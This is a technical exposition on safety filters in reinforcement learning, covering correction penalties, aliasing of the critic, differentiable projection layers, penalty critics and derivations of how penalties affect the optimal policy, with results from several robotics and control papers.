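- With the reward −a², the true value is −1 at 2.5 and −0.25 at 0.5. The blurred critic therefore has a slope of −0.375 at u = 1.5, and the policy moves towards the safe set.
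- With the reward −(a − 2)², the true value is −1 at 2.5 and −2.25 at 0.5. The slope at u = 1.5 is +0.625, and the policy moves further away.

Blurring thus helps when the best action lies inside the safe set and hurts when it lies outside. In most balancing tasks it lies inside, because the safe set surrounds the agent's target, an upright or hovering position. From u = 2 upwards, however, the blurred critic is as flat as the exact one, so blurring does not help a policy that starts far outside the safe set.

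Exploration can help in a similar way. If some of the noisy proposals fall inside the safe set and receive more reward, the agent can learn from them. This too becomes less likely the further the policy is from the safe set.

Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence problems in their experiments when the filter was part of the environment, and concluded that aliasing does less damage there than when the filter is the last layer of the policy. But Kushwaha and Biron found a case in which aliasing halted learning completely.

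### The stalled CartPole runs

In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and the only action is the force on the cart. Kushwaha and Biron's filter limited the cart's position and the pole's angle. They trained SAC agents for 500,000 steps on two versions of the task, with five seeds per version. The results come from the current version of their preprint, for which they reran every experiment after an audit of the earlier versions.

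Without a penalty, four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the other six reached about 136. In a run that failed to learn, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's value estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the full action range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

The critic was therefore flat even in the 45% of the range that the filter did not map to that action. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this to aliasing across much of the range early in training, which produces a critic whose value no longer depends on the action. The policy then has no gradient to follow and keeps producing the same kind of data. Krasowski and colleagues had noticed that projection puts the system at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the safe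 set can become very small. More of the range is then aliased, which may make a flat critic more likely.

Kushwaha and Biron then added their range-scaled penalty to the same runs. With w = 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered fully, reaching returns between 134 and 137 with no violations. The healthy runs were unaffected. In the balancing version, the filter changed the trained agents' actions on only 1.8% of steps. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially.

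The drop from four stalled runs to none, together with the measurements of the critic, is good evidence that the penalty fixed the flat critic in this setting. It is less certain how often such stalls occur elsewhere. The critic's learning rate on CartPole was more than 20 times the rate on the quadrotors, which may have made training more fragile. Kushwaha and Biron also chose the weight of 0.3 on CartPole, so the full recovery there is partly due to tuning.

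They also tested a critic trained on executed actions, with the penalty still in place. It gave the same results on seven of eight tasks, which included quadrotors and simulated walking robots. On the CartPole version in which the cart follows a reference, however, one of the five seeds stalled at a return of 31 and violated a constraint in 92% of its test episodes. The average return over the five seeds was 115, which hides how badly that one failed. The stall is consistent with the storage problem described above, since this critic attaches the penalty to the corrected action and has no data for the unsafe proposals. Across both versions of CartPole, though, one run in ten stalled with this critic and none in ten stalled with the critic trained on proposed actions, so the measured advantage of storing the proposed action comes from a single run.

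## Adding the penalty to the policy's loss

When the filter is the last layer of a deterministic policy, the training signal passes back through the filter's derivative. With u = π(x), the update direction is

∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇Φ(x,u) · ∇q(x,Φ) ].

At an active constraint, the filter's derivative ∇Φ is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, because moving the proposed action in that direction leaves the corrected action unchanged. A penalty in the reward can change only the critic's gradient, which the chain rule multiplies by ∇Φ, so the penalty contributes no gradient to the policy in that direction.

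The remedy is to bypass the critic and add the penalty directly to the loss that the policy minimizes at each sampled state:

L = −q(x,Φ(x,u)) + w‖u − Φ(x,u)‖².

The second term is the per-sample loss. It depends only on the correction in that one state.

### The gradient of the squared correction

When the filter projects onto a convex safe set, the gradient of the per-sample loss can be computed without the filter's derivative, even though the loss contains Φ. Let D(u) = ‖u − Φ(u)‖² be the squared length of the correction, and suppose the proposed action u changes by a small vector e.

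The old corrected action Φ(u) is still safe, though it may no longer be the closest safe action. The new squared distance is therefore at most the distance to that old point:

D(u+e) ≤ ‖u + e − Φ(u)‖² = D(u) + 2eᵀ(u − Φ(u)) + ‖e‖².

The same argument works in reverse. The new corrected action Φ(u+e) is safe, but it may not be the closest safe action to u, so D(u) ≤ ‖u − Φ(u+e)‖². Rearranging gives

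D(u+e) ≥ D(u) + 2eᵀ(u − Φ(u+e)) + ‖e‖².

Projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, so Φ(u+e) lies within ‖e‖ of Φ(u). The two bounds then differ by at most 2‖e‖², which is negligible for small e. Both give the same first-order change, 2eᵀ(u − Φ(u)), and hence

∇‖u − Φ(u)‖² = 2(u − Φ(u)).

The chain rule gives the same result wherever Φ is differentiable. It produces an extra term, −2∇Φ · (u − Φ), but this term is zero because ∇Φ removes the direction in which the correction points. This property, which also blocks the task gradient, makes the penalty's gradient easy to compute.

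This is also the gradient of imitation learning. If the corrected action is treated as a fixed label and the policy is trained to minimize ‖π(x) − label‖², the gradient with respect to the policy's output is 2(π(x) − label). With w in front, the per-sample loss amounts to supervised learning in which the filter labels every sampled state with the closest safe action.

Training with this penalty differs from ordinary imitation in two ways. First, the label changes whenever the policy does, so the program must rerun the filter on the current proposed action. Second, if the proposed action is already safe, the label is that action, so the policy learns nothing from it about which safe action is best.

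The equivalence also depends on the filter projecting the policy's action onto the closest safe action. A policy can also be trained to imitate a backup controller, but the update then points towards the backup action, which may be far from the closest safe one.

### A two-dimensional example

In the earlier wall example, the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it, and the filter lowers the approach speed to 2. Suppose the task has one step and the reward is −(v₁ − 1)² − (v₂ − 2)², where v₁ and v₂ are the executed speeds towards and along the wall. The best action is then (1, 2), which is safe.

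For one active linear constraint with vector a, differentiating the closed-form correction gives ∇Φ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖². Here a = (−1, 0), so the matrix keeps the speed along the wall and removes the speed towards it.

| | Towards the wall | Along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed speed | 3 | 1 |
| Executed speed | 2 | 1 |
| Critic's slope at the executed action | −2 | +2 |
| Task gradient after the filter's derivative | 0 | +2 |
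| Contribution of the per-sample loss, w = 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total update direction | −2 | +2 |

The task gradient alone determines the change along the wall, and the penalty alone determines the change perpendicular to it. The critic's slope would also have slowed the approach to the wall, but the filter's derivative removes that part of the slope.

If each update moves the proposed action by 0.1 times the total, ten updates bring it to about (2.11, 1.89). The robot still executes an approach speed of 2 and earns −1.01, although it could earn 0. Once exploration noise or a larger update takes the proposed speed below 2, the filter's derivative becomes the identity and the critic's slope can pull the speed down to 1.

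If the best approach speed is 4 instead of 1, the critic's slope towards the wall becomes +4, but the derivative still removes it, so the total update direction doesn't change. Outside the safe set, the task objective therefore doesn't counteract the penalty, however small its weight. The proposed action settles at the boundary, which is the best safe choice in this case.

At a corner, where two constraints are active, ∇Φ is zero in both directions, so the penalty is the only signal the policy receives.

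When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the learned critic can restore some slope in the blocked direction. This can't happen with the layer, because the zero slope comes from the filter's own derivative.

### How the loss developed

Researchers arrived at this loss in several steps. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) introduced a network layer that solves a small optimization problem to find the closest safe action for a robot arm. It updated the policy twice on each batch, first using the proposed actions with the constraint violation subtracted from the reward, then using the corrected actions with the full reward. The layer was differentiable, but the policy was not yet trained through it. Each constraint's vector was scaled to length 1, which makes the violation of a single constraint equal to the length of the correction.

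In simulation, a six-joint arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With the double update, it reached an average reward of 700 after 3,250 episodes. It needed 4,950 episodes when the policy learned only from proposed actions, with no penalty, and 5,350 without the filter. Learning only from corrected actions failed, probably because those actions were at first too far from what the policy would have done. The double update combines a penalty with a form of imitation, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

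In *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018) moved the penalty from the reward to the policy update. Their policies divided ambulances among base stations or bikes among docking stations. The shares had to add up to 1, and each region had a minimum and a maximum. Bhatia et al. added up all violations of these limits, multiplied the gradient of the total by a weight, and subtracted the result from the policy gradient. The best weights were 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bikes. The gradient of a violation does not shrink near the boundary, so this penalty behaves like the plain distance rather than its square.

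This method projected each allocation before executing it but did not differentiate through the projection. The update used the critic's gradient at the proposed allocation, even though the critic had learned only from allocations that met the limits. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledged that the critic's value at allocations that violate them is "practically ill defined". A differentiable layer avoids this problem because the update then evaluates the critic only at corrected actions.

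In 2019, Cheng and colleagues instead aimed to use past corrections to guide the policy's exploration, whereas a plain filter only compensates for each unsafe action as it occurs.

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) introduced the squared-distance loss for a differentiable layer in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*. One of their tasks was to keep a building comfortable using as little heating energy as possible. Turning the heating off uses the least energy but violates the comfort limits, so the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. In such cases the gradient through the layer is enough, because it moves the proposed action along the boundary to the best point. But this gradient never points inwards, so it is not enough when the best action lies inside the safe set. Designers often cannot tell in advance which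 case applies, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding the loss unless the constraints are certain to be active.

They used a weight of 10 in the heating task. Over five training runs, the policy trained with gradients through the layer needed about 8% less heating than one that used the same projection without its derivative. This comparison supports differentiating the filter but did not test the additional loss.

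### What a loss on single corrections misses

The per-sample loss does not include future corrections. In the three-step wall example, it is zero for both safe starting speeds, although the faster one leads to larger corrections later. When the filter intervenes in those later states, the loss changes what the policy proposes there, but it does not penalize the earlier action that led there. A policy can therefore keep steering towards states where the filter has to intervene.

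The penalty also has no effect inside the safe set, where any further improvement has to come from the task gradient. When Markgraf and colleagues added the per-sample loss to their fixed-state illustration, the action moved to the boundary and stopped there without reaching the best safe action.

### The penalty critic

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to address both problems. This is a second network, q_pen(x,u), that estimates the discounted sum of current and future correction penalties. It has the same architecture as the task critic but takes the proposed action as input. For each stored step, it learns towards the target

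y = w‖u − Φ(x,u)‖² + γ q_pen(x′,π(x′)).

The policy then follows

∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇Φ(x,u) · ∇q(x,Φ) ] − E[ ∇π(x) · ∇q_pen(x,u) ].

The filter's derivative appears only in the task term, so the penalty term can move the proposed action in any direction. The policy update differs little between the two remedies, as the listing shows.

```
for a batch of stored steps:
    u = π(x)                          # current proposed action
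    v = Φ(x, u)                       # its correction
    g_task = ∇Φ(x, u) · ∇q(x, v)
    g_pen = 2w(u − v)                 # with the per-sample loss
    g_pen = ∇q_pen(x, u)              # or with the penalty critic
    move θ along ∇π(x) · (g_task − g_pen)
```

Unlike a penalized reward, this approach needs separate networks for the task value and the expected penalties, because the task-value network takes the corrected action as input and the penalty network takes the proposed one.

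Like a penalized reward, the penalty critic rates the slower start better in the three-step wall example, so it has a slope even among safe actions. Because a learned critic is smooth, this slope can extend slightly past the boundary and help move unsafe proposals into the safe set. In the fixed-state illustration, the proposed action reached the interior of the safe set.

Aliased proposals share the same future corrections, so an exact penalty critic would have the same slope in the perpendicular direction as the per-sample loss. The per-sample loss computes this slope exactly, while the critic has to learn it from data.

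### Results with a deterministic policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum:** balance a pendulum upright with one motor.
- **Quadrotor:** hover at a fixed point in a vertical plane, with two thrusts and random disturbances.
- **Energy management:** control a building's battery and heat pump to keep electricity costs low and the indoor temperature close to a target.
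- **Navigation:** steer a point-shaped robot to a goal by the shortest path past three obstacles, at least one of which lies between the start and the goal.

Safety and task performance are mostly compatible in the two balancing tasks. In the energy task, whether they conflict depends on which matters more at the time, cost or comfort. They conflict in the navigation task because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best action for the task is usually unsafe.

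Markgraf and colleagues used TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. For each method, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They trained seven policies per setting and tested each on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' other settings without a filter and then left them unchanged.

The table shows average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each method with a penalty, it shows the best result, with the penalty weight in brackets.

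| Task | Filter in environment, no penalty | Filter in environment, reward penalty | Filter as layer, no penalty | Filter as layer, per-sample loss | Filter as layer, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |
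| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |

Without a penalty, the differentiable layer did much worse than the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum. Several of its training runs did not converge. Both remedies improved its return on all four tasks.

The penalty critic had the best layer result on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly agree, and the per-sample loss did best on navigation. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best action lies. In the balancing and energy tasks, it is often inside the safe set, where the penalty critic can reach it. In navigation, it is usually on the boundary, which the per-sample loss reaches more efficiently. The penalty critic also penalizes the robot for corrections later on the path, which may keep it further from the obstacles than the shortest route would.

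The evidence is strongest for navigation, where the per-sample loss did better than the penalty critic at all four weights. On the quadrotor and the energy task, the penalty critic did better at three. On the pendulum, each did better at two, and their best results differ by only 0.6. The standard deviations in the table's settings range from about 5 to 23, though these include variation between test episodes as well as between trained policies. Statistical tests confirmed a more modest claim, that on every task at least one of the two layer remedies performed at least as well as the reward penalty.

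### Returns and interventions

The filter was on during these tests, so a policy could earn a high return without having learned to propose safe actions. The next table shows how often the filter intervened per episode, with w = 2 for every method that has a penalty.

| Task | Filter in environment, no penalty | Filter in environment, reward penalty | Filter as layer, no penalty | Filter as layer, per-sample loss | Filter as layer, penalty critic |
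|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194.2 | 45.9 | 199.7 | 192.5 | 134.9 |
| Energy | 17.2 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Navigation | 83.9 | 97.5 | 81.7 | 40.4 | 39.3 |

On the quadrotor, the per-sample loss raised the layer's return from −66.3 to −49.3 but barely reduced the number of interventions. This is consistent with a loss that stops moving actions inward once they reach the boundary of the safe set. An action just outside the set needs only a tiny correction, but it still counts as an intervention. The reward penalty left far fewer interventions on the quadrotor and none on the pendulum or the energy task. It was the better method on those three tasks for a designer who wants the policy itself to respect the constraints, even though the layer remedies earned higher returns on two of them.

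This pattern reversed in navigation. The reward penalty increased the number of interventions and lowered the return to −48.1 at this weight, while both layer remedies roughly halved the interventions. The number of interventions does not measure the size of the corrections, and a squared penalty is very small for small corrections. A policy can therefore reduce its total penalty while triggering the filter more often.

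### Why the two set-ups coincide for A2C

A2C is one of the algorithms for which the two arrangements give identical updates. Each update depends on an action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The critic estimates values only for states, so A2C computes the advantage from the rewards and the values of the visited states. These are the same whether the program records the action as u or as Φ(x,u).

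Projection moves all the unsafe proposals onto the boundary, so the corrected action has no ordinary probability density there. Gros and colleagues proved in 2020 that the algorithm can adjust the proposed action's probability instead and still obtain an unbiased gradient. In both set-ups, the update is then the advantage times the gradient of log π(u|x), which does not include the filter's derivative. If both start with the same parameters and random samples, they remain identical throughout training.

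By the same reasoning, the penalty critic is equivalent to a reward penalty, because the penalty's advantage is subtracted from the task's. The per-sample loss is still a separate method. For a stochastic policy, it penalizes the distance between the centre of the action distribution and the projection of that centre.

| Task (A2C) | No penalty | Reward penalty or penalty critic | Per-sample loss |
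|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 (0.5) | −7.1 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 (1) | −58.6 (0.5) |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 (0.1) | −24.8 (0.1) |

The table omits the energy task because the published A2C results for the per-sample loss repeat the TD3 figures exactly, which looks like a copying error.

Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the reward penalty usually outperforms the per-sample loss for stochastic policies. On the pendulum, however, the per-sample loss did much better, staying between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight while the reward penalty ranged from −24.6 to −156.4. This may be because the per-sample loss gives the policy an exact direction in each state, whereas a reward penalty affects the policy only through noisy estimates of the return. On navigation, every penalty made the result worse.

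A filter in the environment can also cause serious trouble, as it did for the unpenalized pendulum policies. The filter intervened 170 times per episode, and the return was far below the −11.5 that TD3 achieved in the same setup.

### Computation

For TD3, training with the differentiable layer took between 3.6 and 12.5 times as long as training with the filter in the environment. A reward penalty added no measurable time. The slowdown was smallest for navigation, where the filter only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. On the other tasks, it has to ensure that all possible next states stay inside a safe set, which makes the optimization problem larger and its derivative slower to compute.

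The remedies add little training time once the layer is in place. On the quadrotor, training took 12.0 times as long with the layer alone, 10.5 times with the per-sample loss and 9.0 times with the penalty critic.

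## Whether the penalty changes what the best policy is

Subtracting a penalty from the reward usually changes which policy is best, but two of the papers discussed above appear to disagree about whether it does here. Markgraf and colleagues write that a penalty changes the optimization goal because it steers the policy away from actions that often trigger the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues expect the penalty, combined with filtered training, to lead to an optimal and safe policy, because an optimal policy would never propose an action that brings both a correction and a penalty. They add that in practice the penalty's weight affects the resulting controller, and that the trained policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions.

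The penalty lowers the score of every policy that relies on the filter, but under certain assumptions it does not lower the highest achievable score.

### Why the best return stays the same

The following is a derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. Let J₀(π) be the expected task return of a policy π in filtered training, and let C(π) be the expected discounted sum of its correction penalties before weighting. The penalized return is

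J_w(π) = J₀(π) − w C(π).

Since C(π) is never negative, J_w(π) is never higher than J₀(π).

Now take any policy π and construct its corrected version, π̄, which draws a proposal u from π but outputs Φ(x,u) instead.

1. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so Φ(x,Φ(x,u)) = Φ(x,u).
2. The system therefore executes the same actions under π̄ as under π, visits the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same task rewards. Hence J₀(π̄) = J₀(π).
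3. The filter never changes what π̄ proposes, so C(π̄) = 0.

It follows that J_w(π̄) = J₀(π). For every policy, there is another whose penalized return equals the first one's task return. The best penalized return is therefore at least as high as the best task return, and it cannot be higher because J_w never exceeds J₀. So

max J_w = max J₀ for every w ≥ 0.

If π* reaches this maximum for some w > 0, then J₀(π*) − wC(π*) equals max J₀, which is at least J₀(π*), so C(π*) must be 0. The best policies under the penalty are therefore those that achieve the highest task return and that the filter never corrects in the states they visit. They are the same for every positive w.

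In the one-step task with the limit u ≤ 1 and the reward −(a − 2)², every proposal of 1 or more is optimal without a penalty. With any positive penalty weight, only u = 1 remains optimal, and it still earns −1. The form of the penalty does not change this optimum, as long as the penalty is zero for uncorrected actions and positive for corrected ones. A constant penalty for corrected actions therefore gives the right optimum, but training cannot reach it from a policy far from the safe set.

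For a deterministic policy, the argument also covers the per-sample loss, because the corrected version of the best policy maximizes the task return and needs no correction in any state. At an optimum without corrections, the per-sample loss and the reward penalty are both zero, so the two methods assign it the same value. They assign different values to policies that the filter still corrects, since only the reward penalty counts future corrections. Markgraf and colleagues, however, write that the per-sample loss targets a different optimal value function from a reward penalty.

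Markgraf and colleagues use a similar substitution in the opposite direction to prove that the best return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For any policy that outputs only safe actions, they choose proposals that the filter maps to those actions.

The derivation compares filtered policies only with one another. Whether the best of them is also the best safe policy depends on the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) answers this for a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, executed through the same filter, is also within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.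 The proof assumes bounded rewards, safe starting states, and dynamics and a filter that do not change over time. The theorem holds without a correction penalty, but it allows the policy to keep proposing unsafe actions. In the paper's experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. A filter that simulated each proposed action before allowing it prevented all violations over five training runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. The theorem and the derivation above together imply that the best penalized policy under a perfect filter, for any positive w, is the best safe policy and does not need the filter.

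### Filters that change safe actions or act at random

The derivation holds only if the filter would leave its own output unchanged. Projection meets this condition, but a predictive filter that also minimizes later deviations may not. It can change a safe action now to avoid a larger correction later, and it might change the new action again if the policy proposed it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues minimized only the current deviation during training, so the derivation applies to their training filter.

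To see what can go wrong, consider a filter that starts to intervene before the limit. It leaves proposals up to 0.5 unchanged, and above that it executes 0.5 + (u − 0.5)/2, up to a maximum of 1. To execute an action a between 0.5 and 1, the policy must now propose 2a − 0.5, which costs a correction of a − 0.5. With the squared penalty, the policy maximizes

−(a − 2)² − w(a − 0.5)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (2 + 0.5w)/(1 + w), capped at the limit of 1. The policy still executes 1 for w up to 2. At w = 5, the best choice is to execute 0.75, which lowers the task reward from −1 to −1.56. The penalty now reduces task return because the policy cannot execute the best safe action without a correction.

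A filter that replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones is less of a problem. A stochastic policy can avoid the penalty by making the same random choice itself. A deterministic policy that observes the full state can avoid it by proposing the best action the filter might choose, which is worth at least as much as the average of those actions.

### Exploration noise

The learning algorithm must also be able to represent the corrected version of a policy. It cannot do so when the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation. The corrected version would move all the probability that was beyond the limit onto the limit itself, and a normal distribution cannot concentrate probability at a single point.

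In the one-step task, let the standard deviation be σ = 0.2, and let m be the mean, which the agent can adjust. For each proposal u, let s be the shortfall below the limit, which is 1 − u if u is below 1 and zero otherwise. Let e be the excess above it, which is u − 1 if u is above 1 and zero otherwise. The executed action is 1 − s, so the task reward is −(1 + s)² and the expected penalized reward is

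F(m) = −1 − 2E[s] − E[s²] − wE[e²].

Raising m by a small amount reduces s by the same amount whenever u is below 1 and increases e by that amount whenever u is above 1. The slope of F is therefore

F′(m) = 2P(u < 1) + 2E[s] − 2wE[e].

The best mean is where this slope is zero:

P(u < 1) + E[s] = wE[e].

As m rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution for each positive w.

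- **w = 1:** The difference E[e] − E[s] always equals m − 1, so the condition reduces to P(u < 1) = m − 1. At m = 1.18, the limit lies 0.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of a smaller proposal is indeed about 0.18.
- **m = 1:** Half the proposals fall below the limit, and E[s] and E[e] both equal 0.2/√(2π) = 0.0798. The condition gives w = 0.5798/0.0798 = 7.3.
- **w = 100:** At m = 0.76, P(u < 1) is about 0.884, E[s] is 0.250 and E[e] is 0.0113. Dividing 1.134 by 0.0113 gives about 100.

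| Weight w | Best mean | Proposals corrected | Average task reward with noise | Task reward of the mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 82% | −1.04 | −1 |
| 7.3 | 1.00 | 50% | −1.18 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 12% | −1.60 | −1.54 |

In the last two columns, the filter stays on. With a small weight, the best mean is itself unsafe, because proposals below the limit lose task reward while small corrections incur almost no penalty. With a large weight, the agent keeps its mean well inside the safe set so that noise rarely pushes a proposal over the limit. The mean stays there if the designer switches the noise off after training, and the policy then earns −1.54 instead of −1.

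Less noise reduces the loss in reward. With σ = 0.05 and w = 100, the best mean is 0.97, which earns −1.07 when taken without noise. If the agent can also adjust σ, it does best by shrinking σ towards zero and moving the mean to 1, which recovers the original result in the limit.

Some algorithms keep the noise from disappearing. SAC, for example, adds a bonus for randomness to the return, scaled by a temperature α. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies how this bonus interacts with penalties for failure in a setting without a safety filter. With the bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. But a large enough penalty can make unsafe actions as rare as the designer wants, and above a finite threshold the most likely action is always safe.

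Correction penalties have the same limitation. If the policy in the one-step task can be any distribution, the best policy gives each proposal a density proportional to exp(penalized reward/α). Its most likely proposal is exactly 1 for every positive w, but with α = 0.1, the filter still corrects about 85% of proposals at w = 1 and 37% at w = 100.

The experiments of Massiani and colleagues also show that randomness can reduce task return. In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the most likely path away from the edge and made it longer. In another task, the reward favoured holding a pendulum at 40 degrees from upright, which was further than the motor could sustain. As the temperature rose, the trained controllers kept the pendulum closer to upright. On a simulated one-legged robot, some high-temperature runs learned to stand still instead of hopping. These experiments penalized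 failures, but the mechanism is the same as in the Gaussian example. Return can fall because a noisy policy needs to leave a margin for its own errors.

### Policies that cannot copy the filter

A policy may also lack information that the filter has. For example, a robot's policy might use only a camera, while its filter also uses a distance sensor. Two equally common situations might then produce the same camera image. In situation A, an obstacle limits the action a to at most 1, and the task reward is −(a − 2)². In situation B, the way is clear and the reward is −(a − 3)².

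Without a penalty, the policy should always propose 3. The filter reduces this to 1 in situation A, so the policy earns −1 there and 0 in situation B, for an average of −0.5. No policy can do better, even with full information.

With the squared penalty, the policy pays w(u − 1)² in situation A. The best single proposal is then

u = (3 + w)/(1 + w).

At w = 1, the policy proposes 2 and its average task reward falls to −1. At w = 9, it proposes 1.2 and the average falls to −2.12. The penalty discourages the policy from relying on the filter, although here the filter adds information that the policy cannot get any other way. Giving the policy the filter's inputs would solve the problem.

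A network that is too small to distinguish the two situations has the same difficulty even if it receives all the inputs. Most networks have a milder version of this difficulty, because the corrected policy often has sharp bends where a constraint becomes active, and a network can only approximate them. If the network's proposal is within 0.01 of the corrected action, the correction is at most 0.01 long, because the corrected action is safe and projection picks the nearest safe action. The squared penalty is then at most 0.0001w per step, so the approximation error matters mainly when w is very large.

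### Regions that training learns to avoid

The derivation describes the best policy, but a critic evaluates the agent's current policy. Because the penalized critic includes the penalties for future corrections, it lowers the value of any region where the current policy needs many corrections, even if a better policy would need none.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a narrow corridor in 5 steps or by a detour in 15, with a reward of −1 per step. A fully trained policy drives through the corridor without corrections and earns −5, ignoring discounting. Halfway through training, the policy steers badly and needs a correction of length 1 at every step in the corridor. Its penalized return there is −5 − 5w, which is worse than the detour's −15 if w exceeds 2. Once the robot takes the detour, it stops collecting data in the corridor and may never learn to steer through it. An off-policy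 algorithm can still improve its steering from stored steps, but only while they remain in the buffer.

The penalty does not change the best policy in this example, but training can settle on a worse one. The corridor would stay attractive for longer if the penalty weight were smaller or if the policy had already learned to steer in narrow spaces.

Exploration noise has a longer-lasting effect, because it makes even a well-trained policy need occasional corrections in a narrow corridor. Massiani and colleagues point to a textbook example in which an agent walks along a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. The on-policy algorithm SARSA includes these random steps in its value estimates and learns a route further from the edge. Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, estimates the value of acting without them and learns the shortest route.

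These effects may help explain why every penalty lowered the return of the A2C policies in Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where noise near the obstacles often triggers the filter. They explain the result more generally, saying that safety and performance are hard to balance in this task and that A2C already performed well without a penalty.

### Training with the penalty but without the filter

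A designer can also penalize the correction but still execute the proposed action. In a simulator, this causes no damage and avoids training a policy that depends on the filter. But the derivation no longer applies, because an unsafe action can now earn more task reward than any safe one.

In the one-step task, an unsafe proposal u now earns −(u − 2)² − w(u − 1)² with the squared penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

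u = (2 + w)/(1 + w) = 1 + 1/(1 + w).

The best action exceeds the limit for every finite penalty weight w. It is 1.5 at w = 1 and 1.01 at w = 100. At the limit, the task reward has a slope of 2 and the squared penalty has a slope of zero, so a small enough violation always adds more reward than penalty.

With the plain distance, the penalized reward is −(u − 2)² − w(u − 1). Its derivative is zero at u = 2 − w/2, which reaches the limit of 1 at w = 2. For w ≥ 2, the penalty's slope is at least as large as the reward's, so the best action is 1. In optimization theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint.

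The table applies the same test to the other penalties. It shows the best action in the one-step task when training executes every proposal.

| Penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 5 | w = 50 | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.02 | Never |
| Plain distance | 1.75 | 1 | 1 | From w = 2 |
| Constant | 2 | 1 | 1 | Above w = 1 |
| Bounded, σ = 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.005 | Never |
| CBF-RL, σ = 0.5 and ‖a‖ = 1 | 1.32 | 1 | 1 | From w = 2 |

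The bounded penalty is also flat at the limit, so it cannot be exact here. The CBF-RL penalty can be exact because its barrier-violation term has a slope of 1 at the limit. The constant penalty jumps by w at the limit, so it is exact if w exceeds the most that a violation could gain, which is 0 − (−1) = 1.

With the filter on and no noise, the best proposal is exactly 1 in every cell of this table. The filter prevents an unsafe proposal from earning extra reward, so the penalty only has to break a tie between proposals that earn the same reward.

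In tasks with many steps, the penalty has to match the slope of the long-term task return, which the designer rarely knows in advance. The plain distance penalty is therefore exact only when its weight is above an unknown threshold. A squared penalty with a tighter limit can also keep the best action safe. If the penalty starts at 0.9 instead of 1, the best action at w = 10 solves −2(u − 2) − 20(u − 0.9) = 0, which gives u = 1. The best action is unsafe at smaller weights and needlessly cautious at larger ones.

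### Penalties for violations

When there is no filter, many designers penalize constraint violations instead of corrections. The longer a mistake takes to cause a violation, the larger this penalty must be, because discounting reduces the weight of later penalties.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient penalty size for systems without randomness. They assume that task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once a constraint violation becomes unavoidable, it happens within H steps. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step forever.

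In the best case, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C afterwards. The discounted sum is

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).

A safe action allows the agent to stay safe forever, which is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is worse if the first amount is below the second, and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.106 if violations follow within 10 steps, 1.73 if within 100 steps, and 151 if within 500 steps. The threshold grows exponentially with the delay because discounting shrinks the penalty at each step.

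When C is above the threshold, the optimal policy takes only safe actions. Thomas and colleagues found that the size of C still affected learning in their simulated robot tasks, where a larger C led to fewer violations but slower progress.

They also outline an extension to random dynamics, but it works only in special cases. Let p be the highest acceptable probability of ever violating a constraint, and let q be the smallest probability that an action above this risk level causes a violation within H steps. Their inequalities require qγᴴ to be greater than p, yet they remark that q cannot exceed p, in which case no value of C satisfies the inequalities. The inequalities can hold only if unacceptable actions are much riskier than acceptable ones, so that q is well above p.

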